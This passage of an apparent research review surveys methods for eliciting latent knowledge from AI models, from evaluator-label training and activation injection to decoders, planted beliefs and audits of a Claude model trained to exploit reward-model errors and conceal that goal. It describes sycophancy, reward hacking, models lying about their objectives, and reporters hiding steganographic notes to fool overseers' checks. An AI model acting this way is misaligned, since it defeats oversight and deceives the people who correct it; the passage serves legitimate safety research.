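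The first experiment concerned political balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to 3,240 pairs of opposing prompts from four editorial positions: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Responses labeled with a progressive editor were strong for the progressive prompt and weak for the conservative one, and those labeled with a conservative editor were the reverse. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses with correct labels, no labels or shuffled labels. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,350 new pairs, using a label for an unbiased evaluator that had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally good.

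| | Even-handed pairs | Refusal measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.087 |
| No labels | 49.8% | 0.038 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 0.035 |
| Correct labels (ECT) | 64.8% | 0.005 |

Correct labels clearly help, but they prevent slightly less than half of the damage from the biased data. The grader was also closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as indicative only. The experiment also involves no hidden fact. Before fine-tuning, the model could already follow a request for balance, and it did so better than any of the trained versions.

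The second experiment is closer to ELK because its questions have true answers. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must say whether it is correct. Half of the proposed answers are wrong. A label gives the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which determines how much the evaluator rewards the model for agreeing with a wrong answer. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and the main test used 0%.

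Without labels, the model wrongly agreed with the user on 47.9% of all problems and was right on 51.5%. With shuffled labels, these figures were 47.6% and 48.4%. With correct labels, wrong agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. Only half of the users' answers were wrong, so the model without labels approved nearly all of the wrong ones. The ECT average combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label well with three in which it stayed close to its original habit of agreeing.

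Harris and colleagues also varied the label at test time. Wrong agreement was lowest under the strict labels and rose with suggestibility. The models trained without labels or with shuffled labels agreed at a high rate regardless of the test-time label.

### Whether the model learns the truth or the next evaluator up

The 0% label is well outside the training range, but the behaviour it calls for is not. The published reward rule gives these payments when the user's answer is wrong:

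| Suggestibility label | Where it was used | Reward for rejecting the answer | Reward for agreeing | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | main test | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 17% | choosing which version to keep | 1 | 0.25 | reject |
| 33% | training | 1 | 0.5 | reject |
| 50% | training | 1 | 0.75 | reject |
| 67% | training | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 100% | training | 1 | 1.5 | agree |

For half of the training labels, telling the truth already earned more reward than agreeing. A model could earn the maximum reward by following the rule "tell the truth below 67%, agree above it", and the same rule gives perfect answers at 0%. The model therefore didn't need to generalize to an evaluator who knew more than the ones in training. All of the evaluators in effect knew the correct sum, since the reward depended on it, and they differed only in how much they rewarded flattery.

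The comparison with the unlabelled model also tells us less about rewards that favour flattery, because that model's reward neither favoured nor penalised it on average. Its average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer was exactly 1, the same as for rejecting it, because suggestibility was spread evenly around the break-even point. Apart from a bonus for varied answers, training gave it no incentive to change. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing at 17%, a label they otherwise held out. Overseers asking about a latent variable could not do this, because they would have no correct answers to test against.

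The political experiment doesn't test a better-informed evaluator either. The unbiased position lies between the two moderate ones, so a model could reach it by interpolating.

A model might instead learn to answer for an evaluator slightly better than the best one it has met. To distinguish this from telling the truth, overseers need cases that every training evaluator gets wrong, and some that the next evaluator up would get wrong too. Suppose that training in the vault uses evaluators with one, two or three cameras, and that an evaluator is fooled when the override covers every camera it has. The AI also has the weight sensor. When the diamond is gone, the possible answers are:

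| Cameras covered by the override | Best training evaluator (three cameras) | Next evaluator up (four cameras) | Evaluator who knows where the diamond is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to two | gone | gone | gone |
| Three | **present** | gone | gone |
| Four | **present** | **present** | gone |

The last row matters most because all the training evaluators would reward "present" there. A model that answered "gone" under the all-knowing label therefore could not be copying an answer that training had rewarded in that situation. A model that had learned only to go one step further would get the third camera right and the fourth wrong. The overseers can score the test because they stage the thefts themselves.

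Harris and colleagues report no result of this kind. A simpler version would repeat the addition experiment using only labels above 67%, where agreeing always earns more reward. Truthful answers at 0% would then be much better evidence for the method, though this training would do little to make the model use the label. Another useful control would replace the descriptions with arbitrary codes, because a model could learn an easy numerical rule from percentages without understanding what suggestibility means.

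Even a model that passed the vault test might not believe the label in deployment. It could treat each label as a clue to how its training data was produced, and no real procedure matches the ideal one. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to numbered series of judges. Harris and colleagues reply that the model will usually be uncertain about how it is being evaluated, so a description should have some influence, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. They also accept that labels can be inaccurate. If evaluators have a weakness that nobody has noticed, the labels will omit it, and the model may treat the ideal evaluator as having it too.

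A method from Apollo Research and OpenAI could show whether a model trusts the label. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders without stating those beliefs in the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

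With a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier checkpoint from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. So beliefs about the evaluator can have a large effect on behaviour, as ECT requires. But ECT puts its labels in the prompt, and Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the beliefs there because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

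Overseers could apply the same method to a model trained with ECT. They would teach one copy that its real evaluator in deployment is strict and another copy that the evaluator is easily swayed, then give both the 0% label. If the copies answered alike, the label would be outweighing the model's other beliefs about who is evaluating it. If the second copy agreed with more wrong answers, the model would be tailoring its answers to the evaluator it expected instead of the one the label describes.

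## Altering the model's internal state

Overseers can also alter the model itself while it is running, rather than the scene, the sensors or the evaluator. They change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer, and check whether its answers change to match.

### Asking the reporter to edit the predictor

Abram Demski won a prize in the 2022 contest with a proposal that gets the reporter to help with the edit. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the procedure has four steps:

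1. A person questions the reporter about an ordinary episode.
2. The person picks one question and a different answer to it. The overseers look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the part they changed.
4. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible.

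A later reconstruction of the proposal adds a reset before the last step, so that the reporter doesn't remember the edit.

The change to the model's internal state has to be small because a theft affects some things and not others. If the diamond is gone, the pedestal carries less weight, but the weather outside is the same. A clumsy edit would also alter the model's representation of the weather.

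Suppose the diamond is plainly safe in the original episode. The overseers ask for a state in which it is gone but the predicted video is unchanged. In the small vault, that means changing what the predictor represents about the diamond, the scale and the override, but not the camera. They then ask the reset reporter where the diamond is. An honest reporter reads the edited state and answers "gone". An evaluation simulator relies on the unchanged video and answers "present". The overseers mark "present" wrong because they asked for a theft.

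Real episodes can't do this for the most complicated thefts, because nobody knows the right answer, and a simulator can learn to take account of any record or extra sensor that supplies one. In Demski's design, the overseers know the answer however complicated the theft is, because they specified it. They don't need to be able to carry out the theft, and nothing in the predicted episode is supposed to reveal that they know the answer.

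### Notes that survive the reset

The Alignment Research Center gives two counterexamples. In the first, the edit is impossible in practice. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in some internal language, with each claim's position depending on what the predictor detected first. Answering one question could then require information from throughout the state, so the overseers would have no manageable set of numbers to change.

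In the second case, the simulator passes information to itself through the predictor's state. Resetting the reporter erases its memory but leaves the edit to the predictor's state in place. The reporter can treat one fixed part of that state as a signal. If the signal is normal, the reporter simulates an ordinary viewer. If the signal is altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as "the diamond is gone" and simulates a viewer who knows this. Altering the signal takes a much smaller change than representing a theft, so a search for the smallest change will alter the signal. The answers will also be consistent with each other, because they are what a person imagining the theft would expect.

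Limiting the size of the edit therefore doesn't help by itself. Adding random noise to the edited state might destroy a short note, but the reporter could write many copies of it. Noise may even harm an honest reporter more than a dishonest one, because an honest reporter's answers should change if the noise changes the world that the predictor represents.

Combining noise with a size limit works better, as long as a real edit is small. Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no note takes up one number, noise reverses each copy with a probability of 40%, and the reporter follows the majority of the copies. If a real edit changes 5 numbers and the overseers set the limit at 5, the reporter reads the note correctly about 68% of the time. If a real edit changes 101 numbers, the limit has to allow 101 copies, and the reporter reads the note correctly about 98% of the time. The combination therefore fails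 in the same predictors that make the first counterexample a problem.

Overseers could also train several reporters independently and have one make the edit while another answers the questions. To cheat, the second reporter would need to understand the first one's code. But reporters with similar training might develop similar codes or be able to decipher each other's. Overseers also couldn't tell from a wrong answer which reporter was at fault, since the first may never have made a real edit. They could penalise both, which would still favour honest pairs.

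Perhaps the most promising repair borrows from another prize-winning idea, proposed by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and by an entrant known only as "P". They suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. Compressing the state after the edit might remove the note as surplus information, but the two reporters and the compressor could still learn to pass a note that survives. The Center also describes a compressor that itself simulates a person and stores only what is needed to reproduce that person's conclusions, but isn't sure this is computationally feasible.

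### Rewarding answers that respond to the state

A simpler proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, which doesn't require any particular edit. If two states of the predictor produce the same video, an evaluation simulator gives the same answers about both, but an honest reporter gives different answers if the diamond is there in one state and gone in the other.

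A reporter can earn this reward by randomising. The Alignment Research Center describes one that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the video, with the probabilities a person would assign. In the small vault, a picture of the diamond is wrong one time in eleven, so this reporter answers "gone" to one such picture in eleven. The figures below are shares of all episodes:

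| Reporter | Says "gone" when the camera shows a diamond | Of these, the diamond really is gone | Wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Evaluation simulator | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Randomising | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |

The randomising reporter varies its answers as much as the honest reporter does, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the simulator, so rewarding variation alone could lead to more mistakes.

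Several entrants tried to reward useful variation instead. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guess is good. Random answers are hard to use for guessing activations. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, a technique called steganography. If overseers allow only short, consistent answers, it could still hide information in answers that nothing else depends on, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Center awarded prizes to proposals that required this harder counterexample to defeat them, which assumes that the reporter can find an efficient way to encode the information.

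### Injecting a concept into a language model

Researchers have since tried simpler edits on real language models. They make these edits themselves, so they don't depend on a reporter to make them faithfully.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report a concept that had been added to their activations. To get a vector (a list of numbers) for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the vector at one layer of the network while the model answered. A model that relied only on the text couldn't tell these trials from the trials without it.

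A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released models falsely reported an injection in 100 control trials, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A successful report was good evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report was only weak evidence against one. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, a trial without a successful report has about a 44% chance of containing an injection. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. Weak injections often had no visible effect, while very strong ones made the answers incoherent.

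Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model say "yes" more often, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions. But when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, and just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Another of his experiments is closer to Demski's proposal. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected that word's vector into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the change in internal state must have changed the answer. The new answer was still false, since he had chosen the word.

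An injected vector might also affect the answer directly, by pushing the model towards certain words as it writes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by removing the vector before the model writes its answer. The paper reports that models can still detect that the injection took place. Its main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had no special training for the task.

### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

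The control for affirmative answers matters more in small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it detected an injected thought, along with unrelated questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised the model's preference for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings, so the apparent detections were just a bias towards "yes".

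Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a problem that also applies to models without this bias. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection has an unusual internal state, and no control trial is designed to have one. A model could therefore score well just by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even after instructions to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used, so it doesn't show that those models would fail too.

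*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something has happened but don't reliably identify what. Lindsey's figure of 20% counts only cases where the model named the right concept, so detecting an anomaly can't entirely explain it. But a model could detect an anomaly and then name whichever concept the injection had made most likely to come to mind, without representing that someone had put it there.

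Singh and colleagues would want evidence of such a representation before calling this introspection in a strong sense. They point out that a simple rule, "report an alteration if the activations exceed a threshold", could detect injections accurately without any self-monitoring. ELK doesn't require introspection in that sense, so a simple mechanism would be enough if it also worked for the facts the overseer wanted to know.

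### Training models to report injections

A model can learn to report injections far more reliably than Claude Opus 4.1 did without such training. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Half of the injection training examples contained a concept to identify. The rest included random vectors, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and cases with no injection.

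Hahami and colleagues instead gave a model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and trained the model to identify that sentence. A general bias towards answering "yes" can't improve accuracy on this task. Before training, Llama-1B was right 9.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

| Model | Special training | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | about 20% detected and named | 0 in 100 trials |
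| Qwen 2.5 32B | to detect and name | 95.5% detected, 71.2% named | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | to detect and name | 43.3% detected, 29.1% named | 0% |
| Llama-1B | to locate | 60.6% located | no trials without an injection |

The first row shows results at the best setting, while the last row averages over many layers and strengths. Averaging makes the larger models look weak. Llama-3B's average rose from 14.4% to 34.7% with training, but it had already reached 100% at its best setting before training.

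Hahami and colleagues report that the training transferred to a second task, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Llama-1B's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The average is therefore weak evidence for a general ability, although the trained model reached 100% at some settings.

The detectors of Fonseca Rivera and Africa are more clearly limited to a particular family of edits. When the researchers computed concept vectors in other ways, the trained Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but no more than 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. Inside the model, the effects of different injected concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, which the final layers used to report an injection.

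Detecting an edit also didn't help the models resist it. When injected with vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, all five trained models tested gave the intended wrong answer more often than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any injection, up from 1%.

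### Training a second model to read the first

Overseers might do better to leave the model unchanged and train a separate decoder to read its activations. Such a decoder is closer to the reporter in the SmartVault example.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) created training data by secretly changing a target model's instructions. For example, they might tell the model to act like a pirate and then ask what colour the sky is. They recorded the model's activations while it processed the question, and trained a copy of the model, the decoder, to answer questions about those activations, such as what the model's goal was. They knew the right answers because they had written the instruction. They often left out the activations from the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise learn to repeat the instruction's words.

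In one test, the decoder had to work out a hidden instruction from the target model's activations on the user's message alone. It was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which saw both the message and the reply. In one example, a target model instructed to imitate Claude Shannon mentioned codebreaking. The text would also have fitted Alan Turing, but the decoder correctly described Shannon's work on information theory.

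Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a set of activations. They then tested the decoders on models with secrets. In one game, models fine-tuned never to say a certain word gave hints about it. The decoder found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

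They also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The decoders identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The decoders usually gave an answer even when they were wrong, because they hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some apparent failures came from how researchers scored the answers. On one test for flattery, a decoder answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but its relative preference for "yes" still ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time. Sampling the decoder repeatedly also helped filter out invented details. In the secret-word game, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when the researchers kept only the cases where at least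 eight of ten answers agreed, which were 19.4% of the total.

A more serious problem is that a decoder may reconstruct the text the target model was reading and answer from that, as any outside reader could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. In the vault, a decoder that reconstructed the camera picture and reported what it showed would be an evaluation simulator, even though it had access to everything the predictor knew. The researchers reduced the incentive for this by training on questions that the earlier text didn't answer, about the later part of a model's reasoning. A combined set of changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

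### Explanations that must reproduce the state

Supervised decoders need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a design much like the contest entries that rewarded a reporter for helping another AI. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

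Nobody grades the description for truth, so the verbaliser gets no reward for matching what people already believe. The reward also doesn't require readable text, and some early runs ended in gibberish, so the researchers added a first step of training both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude. After the main training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

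The descriptions might contain a hidden code of the kind the Alignment Research Center described in 2022. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

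The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser might name a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. All of these checks concern the contents of the text, which people can read for themselves, so they don't establish that the descriptions are accurate about what the model was thinking.

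The researchers wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 had unspoken suspicions that it was in a safety test. The descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. They also suggested suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. To test for the hidden belief, the researchers changed things that should affect it. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the measured suspicion. Injecting a vector for "this is a test" increased it, and injecting the opposite vector reduced it.

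This is decent evidence that the descriptions track the belief as it rises and falls, but they don't measure its strength. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 points from each long response. The choice of layer can also matter. In a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to conceal this, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the flaws as a known phenomenon. Auditing agents that used these descriptions could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific flaws but not the general phenomenon.

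### From injected concepts to ordinary beliefs

When a model correctly names an injected concept, information has travelled from its internal state to its answer without passing through the text. A reporter needs a route like this to reveal anything its evaluator can't see. But the experiments establish the route only for certain vectors, layers and strengths. An injected vector for "diamond" also differs from a belief that the diamond is gone, because it can't be true or false and doesn't result from the model's own reasoning. Lindsey acknowledges that the setting is unnatural and that it's unclear how the results carry over to ordinary conditions.

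It is also harder to show that a report depends on the internal state at all when the state is an ordinary belief. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models predicted whether their own knowledge or a false claim in the prompt influenced them more. A simple classifier that saw only the basic representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. A model could therefore have answered correctly from the names alone, without using its beliefs.

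Incentives are a further difficulty. In the injection experiments, the prompt tells the model that the researcher may have injected something, so the model can assume that the researcher knows the answer. An evaluation simulator that could read its own state would report the injected concept, because that is what the researcher believes. It could still give the evaluator's mistaken answer about a theft:

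| Case | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator with access to its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher openly tests for an injected concept, "bread" | bread | bread |
| A real theft behind a false picture | gone | **present** |
| A secret edit that represents a theft, with the picture unchanged | gone | **present** |

The last row is Demski's design. A language-model version would have to change what the model believes about some fact, leave the text unchanged, and ask about the fact without mentioning the edit.

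Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then took the verbaliser's description of the model's state, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector. Injecting this vector made odd answers much more common, and it had a larger effect than a random vector. The system prompt still rewarded even numbers, so the model was apparently acting on a changed belief. The researchers measured only which number the model chose, not what it would have said about the reward, and they warn that the behaviour in this toy setting is fragile.

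Asking about the reward directly would be a poor test, because the model could copy the correct answer from the prompt. Overseers would need to edit a belief that the text suggests but doesn't state, then confirm from the model's other choices that the edit had worked. Without that check, they couldn't tell whether a model that repeated the evaluator's view was an evaluation simulator or was honestly reporting a belief that the edit had failed to change.

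## Planting knowledge so that overseers know the honest answer

Overseers can train a belief into a model and check from its behaviour that the model holds it. If they edit the model's activations instead, they can't be sure that they have changed a belief. Suppose they fine-tune the vault's AI on invented police reports that thieves swapped the diamond for a fake last March, then give it a camera picture that shows the diamond in place. If the AI believes the reports, its honest answer is "gone", even though the reports are false. An evaluation simulator answers "present" if it assumes that its evaluator has seen only the picture.

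The overseers know the planted answer and withhold it from whoever is trying to elicit it from the model. If the model works out that someone planted the reports, it can infer that its evaluator expects "gone", and the overseers still can't tell the two reporters apart. Rewarding correct answers about planted facts could teach a simulator to look for signs of planting. The experiments below mostly avoid this by using planted knowledge to test elicitation methods, not to train the model to disclose it.

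### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted errors in language models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentions Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 37 + 45 he accepts 92 and rejects 82. He also thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. The researchers wrote 12 such sets of questions and fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set.

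When the prompt names Bob, the model's output can differ from what it knows. The reporter in this experiment is a linear probe on the model's activations, trained only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts, "Is this true?" and "Will the character accept this?" always have the same answer, so the probe could learn to track either. The researchers can tell which it learned by testing it on Bob's prompts. A probe that tracks the truth will contradict the model's output there, while one that tracks the character will repeat Bob's mistakes, much as an evaluation simulator repeats its evaluator's.

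The hardest test imitates overseers who can check only simple questions. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, with the size of the smaller number as the measure of difficulty for sums. They reported the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe, which compares the model's activations when "true" and "false" follow the question, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered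 89%.

Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but some on the later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at the best layer on the kind of question it was trained on. Overseers could use this rule too, because it doesn't require knowing the answers to any of the untrusted questions.

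They also fitted an anomaly detector to Alice's easy questions, with no examples of Bob. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of up to 0.95. The scores were lower on the question sets where the models hadn't properly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that the detector was mostly picking up the change in behaviour rather than just the unfamiliar name.

These results are now old, and they come from small models that each answered short questions with one of two words. The experiment also leaves out the case that worries ELK researchers most. When Alice is in the prompt, the model answers using a process that tracks the truth, and the probe learns from that process. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only on questions nobody can check. The vault's evaluation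 simulator is such a model. A probe trained on its easy episodes would learn from correct outputs, but none of them would come from a process that tracks the truth.

### A model that plays to its graders

The next experiment planted a goal as well as facts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed the reward models in RLHF would rate highly.

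The researchers began by continuing the model's pretraining on invented documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to one fictional Oxford study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code that names variables in an unidiomatic style, and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. After this, the model knew about the errors but didn't exploit them. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning.

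A model could earn full marks in this training by learning 47 odd habits, without learning any goal related to reward models. The five remaining errors test for such a goal, because the model had learned about them but was never rewarded for exploiting them. It began to exploit them too. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often than when the article described the preferences of mathematicians or academic reviewers. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results. Much of the generalisation depended on the planted knowledge, since the model generalised much less when the researchers skipped the invented documents.

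The planted goal resembles evaluation simulation, except that the model follows its evaluator's ratings instead of its evaluator's beliefs. One of the 47 errors in the documents is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to being affected by flaws in RLHF, which gives the model a reason to lie about following ratings. An honest answer to "Why is there chocolate in this lasagne?" would mention the reward model, but a model with this goal expects that answer to score badly, so it gives another explanation. The researchers reinforced this habit with prompts designed to extract a confession.

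### Which access mattered in the audit

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. One of its odd behaviours was ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, which was among the five behaviours that training had never rewarded. To succeed, the teams had to explain this behaviour as an attempt to exploit errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

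Three teams received the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. In the training data, roughly 450 of the 4.5 million pretraining sequences, or about one in 10,000, came from the invented documents.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
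| 2 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder, with help from prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret by looking at the texts that activate them most. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. Team 3 prefilled replies with a fake private scratchpad, written as if the model were reminding itself what not to mention, and the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study.

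The training data seems to have mattered most. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only sampled from the model, as team 4 did. Team 4 failed the task, and team 3 solved it in a seventh of the researcher-hours. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and, without the data, couldn't rule out the simplest explanation, that someone had trained each odd habit in directly. The comparison is imperfect because the teams differed in size and experience. Team 3 also had some luck. While preparing to search for terms from the prefilled replies, it found the documents by searching for a fictional name that the document-writing model happened to overuse.

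Team 4 could have succeeded, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors if someone asked about the study by name. The model was hiding its goal, and the difficulty for an outsider was knowing what to ask.

The case for looking inside the model is weaker than the first row of the table suggests. The organisers created Team 1 by splitting a larger team, after one researcher had found the documents with a sparse autoencoder while most teammates were still asleep. Team 1's prompt was a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, and one of the invented documents came up 20th. That search did not use the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything the model knew. The autoencoder may also have succeeded only because the documents resembled the prompt in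 meaning.

It did better in other tests. When the model was writing a recipe that included chocolate, features connected with reward-model errors were active even though the text didn't mention AI. A search by meaning usually failed on such examples. Two of these features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. These results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, but the researchers found them after the game, when they already knew what to look for.

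### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a model to audit itself. They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model answers the user with the adapter off, so the extra training can't affect the answer.
2. The developers switch the adapter on and add a short text telling the model to review what it has just done. In one version, the text is in the first person and describes the model as free of the constraints of its training.
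3. The "honest persona" writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.
4. The developers delete the review, so that the main model never sees it in later turns.

To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. For instance, the second might tell the model to avoid upsetting a user whose essay it was reviewing. The model being trained answered the tasks, and Claude wrote the reviews that the persona should give. Claude saw the answers under both sets of instructions and knew which was which. Dietz and colleagues gave Claude this information because the persona's easiest strategy would be to simulate a reader who saw only the answer if such a reader could have written the reviews. They also tried to discard examples where the fault was obvious from the instructions or the answer.

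They tested the method on an open-source copy of the reward-model flatterer, built on Llama 3.3 70B. None of the persona's training examples contained the planted errors. Half of the test answers exploited one of these errors, and the rest exploited none.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited model, adapter off | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
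| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The paper's headline compares 96% accuracy with a baseline near 0%, but these are different measures. On exploiting answers alone, accuracy is 96.6%, against a baseline of 0%. On exploiting and clean answers together, it is 96%, against a baseline of 50%, because a model that never admits to exploiting is still right about every clean answer. The improvement is large on both measures.

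The second row is a control for surface cues. Ordinary Llama had never read about the planted errors, yet it caught almost half of the answers that exploited them. Dietz and colleagues describe the errors as invisible to outsiders, but a reader could find chocolate in a lasagne suspicious without knowing about the fictional Oxford study. The rise from 46.1% to 96.6% also combines two changes, because the persona had both the audited model's knowledge and training in how to review. The researchers could separate these by giving ordinary Llama the same adapter training and having it review the same answers, but they don't report that comparison.

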